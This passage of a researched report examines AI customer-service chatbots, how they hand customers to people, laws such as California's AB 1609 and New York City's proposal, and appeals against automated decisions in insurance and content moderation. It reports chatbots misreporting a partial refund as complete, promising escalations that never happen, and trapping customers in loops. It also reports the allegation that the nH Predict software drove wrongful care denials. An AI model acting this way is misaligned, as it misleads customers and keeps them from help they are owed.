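- What the AI has done, what it tried without success and how things stand.
- The reason for the escalation, with the evidence for it.
- The saved state of the task, so that work can resume from the same point.
- A suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion.

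A sample conversation from Alibaba shows why the customer's own words matter. A customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The worker who took over checked the order, found a service fee that the customer had not claimed, and refunded the remaining 55. If the worker had received only a summary saying that the refund was complete, they might not have looked for the missing money. A chatbot's conclusion can anchor an employee's judgment, much as an AI's draft can anchor a doctor's.

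Software companies advertise this part of the service heavily. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, Salesforce says its screen for employees is the same one the AI used, and Genesys says its system can pass on the full history. These vendors' claims describe features and don't show how often an employee reads the history before replying. Passing on the history can work, and one of the Lending Standards Board's shoppers praised a bank where nobody asked for the same details twice.

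The employee's first reply can also come too quickly. Zhang and Narayandas studied 138 customer-service agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year for *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. AI-generated reply suggestions made the agents 22% faster, which generally helped. But according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, when a person answered very fast after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected that they were talking to another bot. In those conversations, slower replies improved customers' mood.

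The company in the study gave agents the tool on different dates, and the researchers checked that the timing was random, so the evidence for the tool's effect is fairly convincing. The benefit of a delay is less certain because the experiment did not directly assign agents to wait before replying. Making customers wait on purpose also seems a poor remedy when the queue is already long. An employee could instead open with their name and a detail from the transcript to show they have read it.

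The employee's power to change the outcome matters most. One adviser said they could offer a Lending Standards Board shopper only general information, which is no more than many chatbots can do. Zhang and Narayandas found a similar limit in repeat complaints about problems such as failed deliveries. AI suggestions helped agents reply faster, but customers' mood barely improved because better messages didn't solve the problems. A hand-off therefore needs to reach someone with the authority to issue a refund, order a repair or reconsider a disputed decision.

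### Where hand-offs break down

In a dead end, the customer has no way forward. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence*, a collection of stories from a UK complaints service, describes an eBay seller whose listing for a grapefruit spoon was removed under the site's knife policy. The chatbot offered a list of topics, the seller answered "none of these", and the chatbot offered the same list again. The seller gave up after four rounds.

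Some customers get stuck because the system is designed for people who already have an account. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* ("I don't have an account. How do I log in?") describes complaints collected by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In one, a debt collector demanded payment from a person who said they didn't owe the debt. The phone system asked for account details and the chatbot told them to log in, but the person was complaining because they had no account.

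Other companies send the customer to a different channel. In one of the Lending Standards Board's examples, a customer works through several menus, confirms that they want to speak to someone, and receives a phone number with office hours. The number does not help someone who chose webchat because they are deaf or at work. Consumentenbond could not find a phone number for 23 of its 100 companies, so some companies may not offer even this route.

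Customers who switch channels often have to start again. Consumentenbond found chatbots at 64 of the companies, and 35 companies gave customers no way to save the conversation. Without a copy, a customer can't easily show an employee what the chatbot promised. Moffatt's screenshot was important in the dispute with Air Canada.

An escalation that nobody receives is the hardest failure to detect. HotNews.ro retells another complaint, about a bank customer who disputed a transaction by chat. An agent promised that the bank would open a case and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours, but nothing happened. A second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the case, made the same promise and could not supply a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent.

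SCOPE's test would count a promise that "a colleague will call you tomorrow" as an escalation, because it checks only the chatbot's reply. A company that measures hand-offs this way would record a success whether or not anyone called. A simple safeguard is to let the chatbot say it has opened a case only after the case system has returned a number, and to give that number to the customer. Staff can then compare the promises in the transcripts with the cases in the system.

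The charity Citizens Advice has looked at the experiences of people who deal with essential services, such as energy and banking, without access to a human adviser. Eastern Eye reports that 49% of them felt stress or frustration, 44% had to wait longer for a solution, 27% felt powerless and 14% gave up. The article gives no sample size and no comparison with people who did reach an adviser, some of whom must also have been frustrated. The share who gave up is still worrying, because people can't easily do without electricity or a bank account.

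### Why a few more escalations create long waits

Suppose a chatbot receives 15,000 conversations a day and passes 3,000 of them to staff, who are busy 80% of the time. Staff could then handle at most 3,750. If the chatbot passes on 3,500 after a software update, staff will be busy about 93% of the time, even though the share of conversations that stay with the chatbot has fallen only from 80% to about 77%.

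The simplest queueing formula divides the load by the spare capacity. If ρ is the share of time that staff are busy, then

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ)

measured in handling times, where one handling time is the average length of a conversation with an employee. At 3,000 escalations, the wait is 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 handling times. At 3,500, staff are busy 93.3% of the time and the wait is 0.933 / 0.067, or 14. Escalations rose by a sixth, but spare capacity fell by two thirds, and the wait depends mainly on spare capacity.

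The formula assumes a single server, as if one extremely fast employee dealt with everyone in turn. It also assumes that customers arrive at random, that handling times follow an exponential distribution and that nobody leaves the queue. A real team has much shorter waits, because a customer can go to whichever employee becomes free first.

The average chat at Taobao lasted 462 seconds, so handling 3,750 chats in a 12-hour day means having about 40 open at once. The standard formula for a queue with 40 servers gives an average wait of about 7 seconds at the lower load and 99 seconds at the higher one. Hardly anyone would complain about either wait, but the higher load makes it fourteen times as long and raises the share of customers who have to wait at all from about 12% to 57%.

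The team is also now close to its limit. If conversations became 7% longer on average, staff would have no spare capacity and the queue would tend to keep growing. That could easily happen if the chatbot gets better at simple requests and leaves staff with the hard ones. Escalations also tend to bunch, since a faulty bill or a network failure sends many customers to the chatbot in the same hour. Customers who give up may come back later and add to the load.

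The company would need about a sixth more staff to make them busy only 80% of the time again. It could also book call-backs for quieter hours, which would spread the work out but not reduce it. Starting in January 2027, California will require large companies to offer a person within 15 minutes or book a call-back.

### Who gains when nobody is transferred

Many companies judge their chatbots by the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. The rate includes customers who get the right answer, but also those who give up and those who leave with an answer they later discover is wrong. A manager can therefore shorten the queue for an employee and improve the rate by hiding the button that requests one, even if the chatbot solves no more problems.

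At 34 of the companies that Consumentenbond examined, customers could not see in advance that the chatbot could put them through to staff. The association also asked more than 10,000 panel members about their experiences, and 71.2% said the chatbot had given them no answer or help, though people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Many of these unhelpful conversations could still have counted as contained, meaning that they ended without a transfer to staff.

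Companies save money when chatbots keep customers from reaching staff, but customers bear much of the cost. HotNews.ro cites an older US estimate that a company saves about 70 cents for each conversation that never reaches an employee. At that rate, keeping 500 customers a day from reaching staff would save $350 a day. A dozen $30 late fees would exceed that amount, but the customers would pay them. In one complaint to the US bureau, a bank customer tried to pay a credit-card bill on its due date, couldn't reach a person through the chatbot's menus, and had a late fee and a mark on their credit record the next day.

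A high containment rate can eventually hurt the company too. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises businesses, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made their interactions with companies easier, but 87% considered the option of a human agent essential. When Gartner asked those unwilling to use AI for service what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. Gartner also says that customers who go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again.

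These are stated preferences, and people may rarely use an option they call essential. Ofcom quotes one participant who didn't want to speak to a human: "I just want them to say, someone is dealing ..." A visible button for reaching staff may reassure such customers without adding many to the queue. A company could test this by showing the button to a random half of its customers and counting how many use it.

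Contracts with software vendors can change the incentive. A vendor paid for every conversation earns the same whether or not its chatbot helps, while a vendor paid only for resolved cases has a reason to resolve more of them. PYMNTS reports that since May 2026 Zendesk has separately counted conversations that an AI starts and a person finishes, and says in its summary that Zendesk no longer charges for them. This protects companies from paying for an AI's unfinished work. But a vendor that earns nothing after a transfer also has a reason to delay transfers, so the new incentive partly resembles the old one.

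The effect depends on who decides that a case is resolved. If the vendor's software counts a case as resolved whenever the customer stops writing, the company is charged the same whether the customer got help or gave up. To tell the difference, the company could wait to see whether the customer comes back. At Taobao, where people handled nearly all the chats in the study, 43% of customers made contact again about the same issue within seven days. If the rate were the same for a chatbot whose vendor had charged for 1,000 chats in which the customer stopped writing, 430 of those customers would have returned with the problem unsolved.

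A seven-day rule would remove those cases from the bill, but the bill would still include conversations with customers who gave up for good or still believed a wrong answer. To find them, someone other than the vendor has to read a random sample of closed conversations and ask some of the customers what happened next. If all the customers replied, checking 200 conversations would give the true resolution rate to within about seven percentage points.

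## Laws that require access to a person

A company that saves money when customers fail to reach its staff has little reason to make them easy to reach, so some lawmakers have started to require access to a person. Their rules mix three duties that people often confuse: telling customers that they are talking to a machine, offering them a person, and giving that person the power to resolve the matter. A company can perform one of these duties without the others, for example by disclosing that its chatbot is a machine but never transferring anyone, or by connecting every customer who asks to an employee who is not allowed to issue refunds.

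### California's AB 1609

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act, known as AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). National Law Review notes that it can apply to businesses based outside California.

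A covered business may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable customer would probably mistake the chatbot for a person, the business must state clearly, in the same medium, that the chatbot isn't one.

During regular business hours, the business must also offer a simple way to ask for a person on every customer-service channel. A typed command, a spoken request or a menu choice is enough. The business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After connecting them, it must try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. These limits don't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

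A business that misses a limit has a defence if it made a good-faith effort to comply, which means using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. A retailer that staffed sensibly for December and still fell behind in a sudden rush could probably rely on this defence. A retailer whose customers wait an hour every Monday would find it much harder to use, because it could have predicted the queue. The act separately excuses emergencies, computer outages and unforeseen events.

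Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, including billing and insurance. Credit bureaus are also exempt, as are telecoms and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. Pharmacies can meet the 15-minute requirement by returning a call within one business hour. The act also appears to leave out services that have a free version and a paid upgrade, which would exclude many apps and social networks.

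Another gap comes from the definition of a customer, which depends on having an account address in California. The act may therefore not protect someone without an account, like the person in the earlier US complaint who was told to log in to dispute a debt.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but it is unclear from the text whether each affected customer counts as a separate violation. If so, failing 1,000 customers could cost nearly $10 million. If one badly designed chatbot counts as one violation, the penalty would hardly matter to a company of this size. Customers can't sue under the act, but according to National Law Review, they might be able to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation.

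### "Agent" at 4 p.m. and at midnight

Suppose a customer in Fresno types "agent" into a covered retailer's chat window at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the retailer's staff work until 6 p.m. The chatbot must treat the word as a request for a person. The retailer must then either connect her by 4:15 or offer her a call at, for example, 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

The retailer makes that choice. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have let the customer choose between waiting and an appointment, get an estimate of the wait, and pick text, email or telephone. The final act contains none of this. If she wants to stop an order that ships on Tuesday evening, the retailer could call her on Wednesday, too late to help, and still meet its legal duty.

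If the retailer connects her at 4:15, the employee can still put her on hold several times, for up to an hour in total. The wording doesn't make clear whether the first 15 minutes count towards that hour, so she could wait 60 minutes, or perhaps 75, without the retailer exceeding any limit.

The same customer has almost no rights under the act at midnight, because the retailer has to offer a route to a person only during its customary customer-service hours. The retailer still may not pass the chatbot off as human, but it doesn't have to tell her when staff will be back. If it leaves the button on overnight, her request probably triggers the duty to offer an appointment, so a cautious lawyer might advise turning the button off. A company that staffs its chat all night would have to try to meet the 15-minute limit at midnight too.

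Under the act, regular business hours include ten hours a day over a five-day week, or eight hours a day over a full week. It is unclear whether this sets a minimum. If it doesn't, a company could reduce its obligations by shortening its opening hours.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would do more for customers who seek help outside business hours. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) explains that if no employee were available or the queue were unreasonably long, a company would have to tell customers how else to get help. It could, for example, give its opening hours, or let them leave a message and say when it would reply.

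At 4 p.m. she could ask for a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without giving a reason. But New York City sets no time limit, so a 25-minute wait that would miss California's target might be acceptable there.

New York City's proposal would cover many more companies than AB 1609. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does "substantially all" of the communicating. An old-fashioned telephone menu would therefore count. Companies would have to disclose the automation at the start of every conversation, even if nobody would mistake the system for a person.

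The rule would also regulate the information the machine gives people. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a ban on advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or erroneous information. AB 1609 has no equivalent ban. But one wrong answer might not break the rule, and it would not cover airlines, so it would not have helped Air Canada's customers.

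If a company offered no route to a person, the city would presume that it was acting deceptively unless the company rebutted this. PYMNTS reports that companies would keep logs for three years showing whether each conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what the system did next. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation within two years.

National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* warns that a separate bill, the POWER Act, could let customers sue over violations for up to $2,500 each. These claims could matter far more than the fines if thousands of customers joined one case.

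The rule is not yet law. National Law Review dates the public hearing to 19 November, but Legal 500, writing later, gives 18 December. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), dated 26 November, still lists the rule as proposed.

### Brazil, Spain and the rest of Europe

Brazil's Federal Decree 11,034 of 2022 requires companies in federally regulated sectors to have people answering the telephone for at least eight hours a day. Srivastava, a partner at an Indian public policy firm, calls it the most direct of the foreign models he discusses, though he thinks India need not copy any single one. He says the decree guarantees that customers can always reach a person, but an eight-hour minimum seems to let companies rely on bots alone at night.

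Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 covers large companies and suppliers of essential services such as energy. Customers can ask for a person instead of an automated system, and companies must answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. Spain gave companies a year to adapt. The time limit is much shorter than California's, but it applies to a company's overall performance, whereas California's runs from each customer's request.

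Srivastava reports that two Dutch regulators, one for consumer protection and one for data protection, jointly warned in October 2025 that chatbot loops were trapping more and more customers. They argued that consumer law already requires companies to make human contact available. Their statement creates no new duty, but it shows companies how the regulators interpret a law that the regulators can enforce. The Dutch draft guidance of November 2026 is more specific and lists sensitive topics for staff, but it is not binding either.

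The two authorities also asked the EU to write the requirement into the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer-protection law. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under it yet.

| Place | Status | Access to a person |
|---|---|---|
| California | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
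| New York City | Proposed | One-step transfer, or instructions for getting help; no time limit |
| Brazil | Binding | Human telephone service at least eight hours a day |
| Spain | Binding, after a year to adapt | On request; 95% of calls within three minutes on average |
| Netherlands | Regulators' reading of existing law | Must be available |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned | Requested by the Dutch regulators |

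Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued more general guidance in March 2026. According to Srivastava, the guidance confirmed that consumer law applies fully to AI that deals with customers. This should help someone misled by a chatbot, but it does not give them a right to be transferred to a person.

### What the person can do

US states have mostly legislated on disclosure. Maine and Utah, for instance, require companies to identify chatbots in some circumstances. National Law Review contrasts those laws with California's, which also regulates access to staff. Disclosure costs companies little and keeps customers from mistaking a chatbot called "Sam" for an employee, but it doesn't help customers who already know they are talking to a machine and want to talk to a person instead.

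AB 1609 and the New York proposal both add access to a person, but neither clearly requires that person to have any authority. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the California bill in January, he promised customers "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The final act defines a customer service agent only as a person who provides service or support for the business.

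In a June letter opposing the bill, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute limit, or only one who could resolve the issue. Under the final definition, a contractor who can only read out the returns policy appears to be enough.

The most serious weakness of these laws is that access to a person doesn't guarantee help. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that staff will solve customers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority, according to National Law Review. Srivastava suggests that the Air Canada dispute would probably never have reached a tribunal if the passenger, Moffatt, had been able to reach a person. But Moffatt did speak to an employee on the day of the chatbot's mistake, and no evidence shows that they discussed the deadline.

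A duty to resolve every matter would be hard to enforce, partly because some customers ask for money the company doesn't owe them. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Lawmakers could avoid that question by requiring only that the employee see the conversation, correct plain errors in the account, and pass disputes to a named colleague who can decide them by a set date. For some automated decisions, European data-protection law already goes further than customer-service rules by giving people a right to human intervention.

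### Cost, rushed calls and telephone lines

Opponents of AB 1609 objected most strongly to its cost. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) predicted "massive costs" that would lower the quality of service and raise its price. Srivastava estimates that an AI interaction costs about $0.50 and a human one $6 or more. If the law led to 1,000 more human conversations a day at one company, at $6 each, the company would pay about $2.2 million a year. That is less than half a percent of revenue for the smallest company covered, but it could be a noticeable share of profit for a retailer with thin margins.

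The cost also depends on the time limit. The bill originally allowed five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. If the team in the earlier example, which handles about 40 chats at once, is busy 93% of the time, the same queueing formula predicts that about one customer in 10 would wait more than five minutes, but only about one in 300 would wait more than 15. A reasonably staffed company should therefore meet the final 15-minute limit on most days, and it can offer appointments on the others.

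A union, District Council 9 of the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, 2026). Call-centre workers have an interest in more human service and CalChamber's members have an interest in less, but neither interest determines whether customers would benefit.

PYMNTS reports that CalChamber also argued that a fixed limit on waiting times would push employees to end calls early to reach the next person. This is plausible, especially because the act measures how soon a conversation starts and not whether it helps. A company can reduce the pressure by hiring staff or booking call-backs. It can also count how many customers return with the same problem, which would reveal rushed calls that waiting times don't show.

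CalChamber says that handling account problems by phone also raises security risks, since an impostor may talk an employee into changing someone's details. But AB 1609 doesn't require a company to make changes over the phone or to skip identity checks. An employee can join a chat after the customer has logged in, and refuse a risky request until the customer proves who they are.

A business that offers no telephone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to start one, provided customers can promptly reach a person in another way. PYMNTS gives the date as 1 January 2026. The later date in the act creates a loophole, because a company could close its phone line in the three months after the governor signed and still qualify for the exemption. This would hurt customers who find typing difficult, even if the company's chat service met every limit.

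### Measuring the effects

It is too early to judge most of these laws by their results. AB 1609 has not taken effect, New York's rule may still change, and companies in Spain have had only their year to adapt. Brazil's decree has been in force for much longer, so its effects should be easier to measure, but Srivastava's account gives no figures on whether customers now reach a person sooner or get more problems solved.

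Researchers could test California's law by comparing companies a little above its $500 million revenue threshold with similar ones a little below it, before and after January 2027. Waiting times alone would show only whether companies complied. To find out whether customers were better off, researchers would also need to know how many came back about the same problem, how many got their money and how many gave up. New York's proposed logs would record whether a customer asked for a person and where the system sent them, so the city would still have to ask customers what happened next.

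## What happens when someone contests an AI decision

A customer who reaches an employee may want to contest a decision, which means disputing it and asking someone to reconsider it. The decision might be to refuse a loan, delete a video or end insurance cover. The result can depend on the deadline, who pays during the review, and whether the reviewer works for the company that made the decision.

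### One appeal, from notice to correction

Suppose an 80-year-old woman in Ohio is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility. She has Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Her insurer uses software that predicted a 17-day stay, and the insurer decides to stop paying after Friday.

The facility has to give her written notice at least two days before her cover ends, so that she knows about the decision and can contest it. The notice arrives on Wednesday. The standard form includes the end date and instructions for appealing, but no indication of whether software predicted that date.

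She also needs to know why the insurer thinks she can go home, but under Medicare's fast-track procedure, the insurer sends a detailed explanation only after she appeals. She has until noon on Thursday to appeal, while patients who are refused a treatment in advance have 65 days.

Meanwhile the insurer's decision stands. If she stays past Friday and loses, she may owe the facility for the extra days, so she has a strong reason to leave even if her case is good. Making the insurer pay until the review ended would remove that pressure, though it would encourage some hopeless appeals.

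A Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body under contract to Medicare, reviews her case. Patients who are refused a treatment in advance appeal first to the insurer. The insurer must assign the appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision, and that person must be a physician if the dispute is about medical need.

The reviewer sees the patient's medical records, the insurer's explanation and anything she wants to add. New evidence can change the result even if the original decision was reasonable. For example, a physiotherapist's note might show that she still can't climb the stairs to her flat.

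Reviewers can decide a case afresh or look only for errors. When an insurer ends a patient's cover for skilled care, a reviewer deciding afresh asks whether she still needs that care. A reviewer looking for errors asks whether the insurer had adequate grounds, and may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. The outside body that hears her appeal decides afresh, and the insurer has to show that ending her cover is correct. If the dispute reached a federal court, several stages later, the judge would mainly ask whether substantial evidence supported the last decision.

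If she wins, the insurer has to keep paying, but it can send a new notice when it thinks her condition has improved. Winning also doesn't help other patients. If the software underestimates recovery times for everyone with a broken hip and dementia, somebody at the insurer has to notice the pattern, find the earlier cases and reopen them, which an appeal doesn't normally require.

### Rights under European data-protection law

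Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

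The word "solely" limits this right, because a company could claim that an employee took the final decision. The EU Court of Justice made that claim harder to use in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would say it had decided nothing.

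In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in terms they could understand, which personal data the assessment had used and how, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

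Such an explanation helps an applicant contest a decision because it shows them what to check. If they would have passed with three years at one address and the agency's file shows three months, they can send a tenancy agreement. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

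The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't exempt a decision from the rules.

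The UK approach makes useful automation easier to introduce, but it relies more on people objecting afterwards. That is a serious weakness if only about one person in nine objects, as in US health insurance.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person made the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't entitle the person to a new decision, and it applies only where other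 EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The EU's AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main high-risk duties but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

It is less clear who can already use this right. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its credit model won't legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the article itself. Both readings seem possible until a court decides.

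Another provision may limit the right for longer. If a high-risk system was already in use before the new dates, the amended Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a bank that installed a model in 2026 avoid Article 86 until it significantly changed the model's design. For now, someone refused credit would do better to rely on the GDPR as well.

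Enforcement is also uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had not yet appointed the national authorities that supervise certain AI systems.

### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms use software to remove posts without a person's approval. The platform must tell the user why it acted and whether it used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the process. Small companies are generally exempt.

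This arrangement directs human effort to the decisions people object to, which makes sense for services that handle millions of posts a day. But a removed post usually stays down during the review, so a shop that loses its advertisement the day before a sale gains little from winning its complaint a week later.

The European Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through these complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Not all the original decisions were automated. The reversal rate shows that complaints often succeed, but it doesn't measure the error rate among unchallenged decisions.

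YouTube's pandemic figures show how rare appeals can be. Uploaders challenged about 320,000 of the 11.4 million removals between April and June 2020. About half of those appeals succeeded, reversing 1.4% of all removals. Many uploaders who did not appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, while some may have abandoned their accounts or thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, and their decisions don't bind the platform. According to the Commission, they handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

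That rate is higher than the platforms' own 30%, as one would expect if independent reviewers are more willing to find fault. But the two groups of cases differ, because only a tiny, probably very determined minority of users goes to an outside body. Some reversals also happen by default, without an outside reviewer judging the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, has ruled for users when a platform did not supply the disputed content.

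### Medicare Advantage appeals

The best national figures on contested insurance decisions come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Prior authorization means an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions.

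KFF's figures show what happens when people contest large numbers of decisions, but not all these refusals involved AI. Insurers use software to review some requests, and the federal data don't record which ones, so the figures can't show whether AI makes wrongful refusals more common.

An insurer can reverse a refusal on appeal without having made a mistake the first time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment, which the appeal then supplied. The patient may still have waited weeks for care.

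Insurers' reversal rates range from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Centene may have wrongly refused more requests, or it may have reversed decisions more readily once the paperwork was complete. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so appeals changed about 0.8% of all its refusals. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies' original decisions.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of its refusals, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. Part of the gap may exist because doctors can generally send traditional Medicare a corrected request without appealing, so simple paperwork problems are less likely to become appeals.

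### Why 80.7% is not the error rate

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so we can't conclude that four out of five refusals were wrong. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal when the case is strong or an obvious document is missing. Other patients may be too ill to appeal, may not know that they can, or may accept a cheaper treatment.

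Suppose for simplicity that every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. The appeals then identify about 380,000 wrong refusals out of 4.1 million, or 9.3%. The rest depends on u, the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong:

overall error rate = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × u)

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | All refusals that were wrong | Number of wrong refusals |
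|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 740,000 |
| 40% | 44.7% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7%, the same as appealed refusals | 80.7% | 3.3 million |
| All | 97.8% | 4.0 million |

Every row is consistent with KFF's figures, so based on the appeals, the error rate could be anywhere between 9% and 98%, a range too wide to be useful. The first and last rows are implausible, but the data can't show which of the middle rows is closest to the truth.

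A random review would narrow the range quickly. Suppose independent doctors examined 1,000 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed and found that 200 were wrong. Then u would be 20%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points, and the overall error rate would be about 27%. Roughly 725,000 patients would have received a wrong refusal and never challenged it. At half an hour per case, the review would take 500 hours.

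The doctors would need to ask for missing records, because an incomplete file would make a wrong refusal look right. They should also note whether the insurer already had enough information to approve the request, since the hospital needs a better form if it forgot to attach a scan, but the insurer needs a better reviewer or better software if it overlooked the scan.

Studying AI's role in errors would require the insurers to record when software influenced a refusal. Reviewers could then draw 1,000 cases with software and 1,000 without, and estimate the difference in error rates to within about 3.5 percentage points. The rates might still differ because insurers use software for different kinds of requests. Medicare's administrators are testing the collection of more detailed data by plan and service, which would make it easier to compare similar treatments.

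### The nH Predict lawsuit

Selection bias also affects the best-known US lawsuit over AI and insurance refusals. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The program predicts what care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

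The plaintiffs put the program's error rate at about 90%, because more than 90% of contested refusals were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the appeals establish an error in about 0.18% of refusals. The true rate could be far higher, but the plaintiffs would need a review of unappealed cases to prove it.

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, its subsidiary Optum said the program helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

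The court has not yet decided who is right. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case now depends mainly on whether UnitedHealth kept the promises in its agreements, and much less on whether insurers should use such software.

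In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, these include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment. The plaintiffs still want to represent other patients as a class, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for that request. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the rule that courts shouldn't second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

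Nearly three years after the families sued, the parties were still arguing about evidence and procedure. A lawsuit can force a company to reveal how its system works, which an individual appeal rarely does, but it is too slow to help a patient who has to leave a nursing facility within days.

### Second readers in clinics

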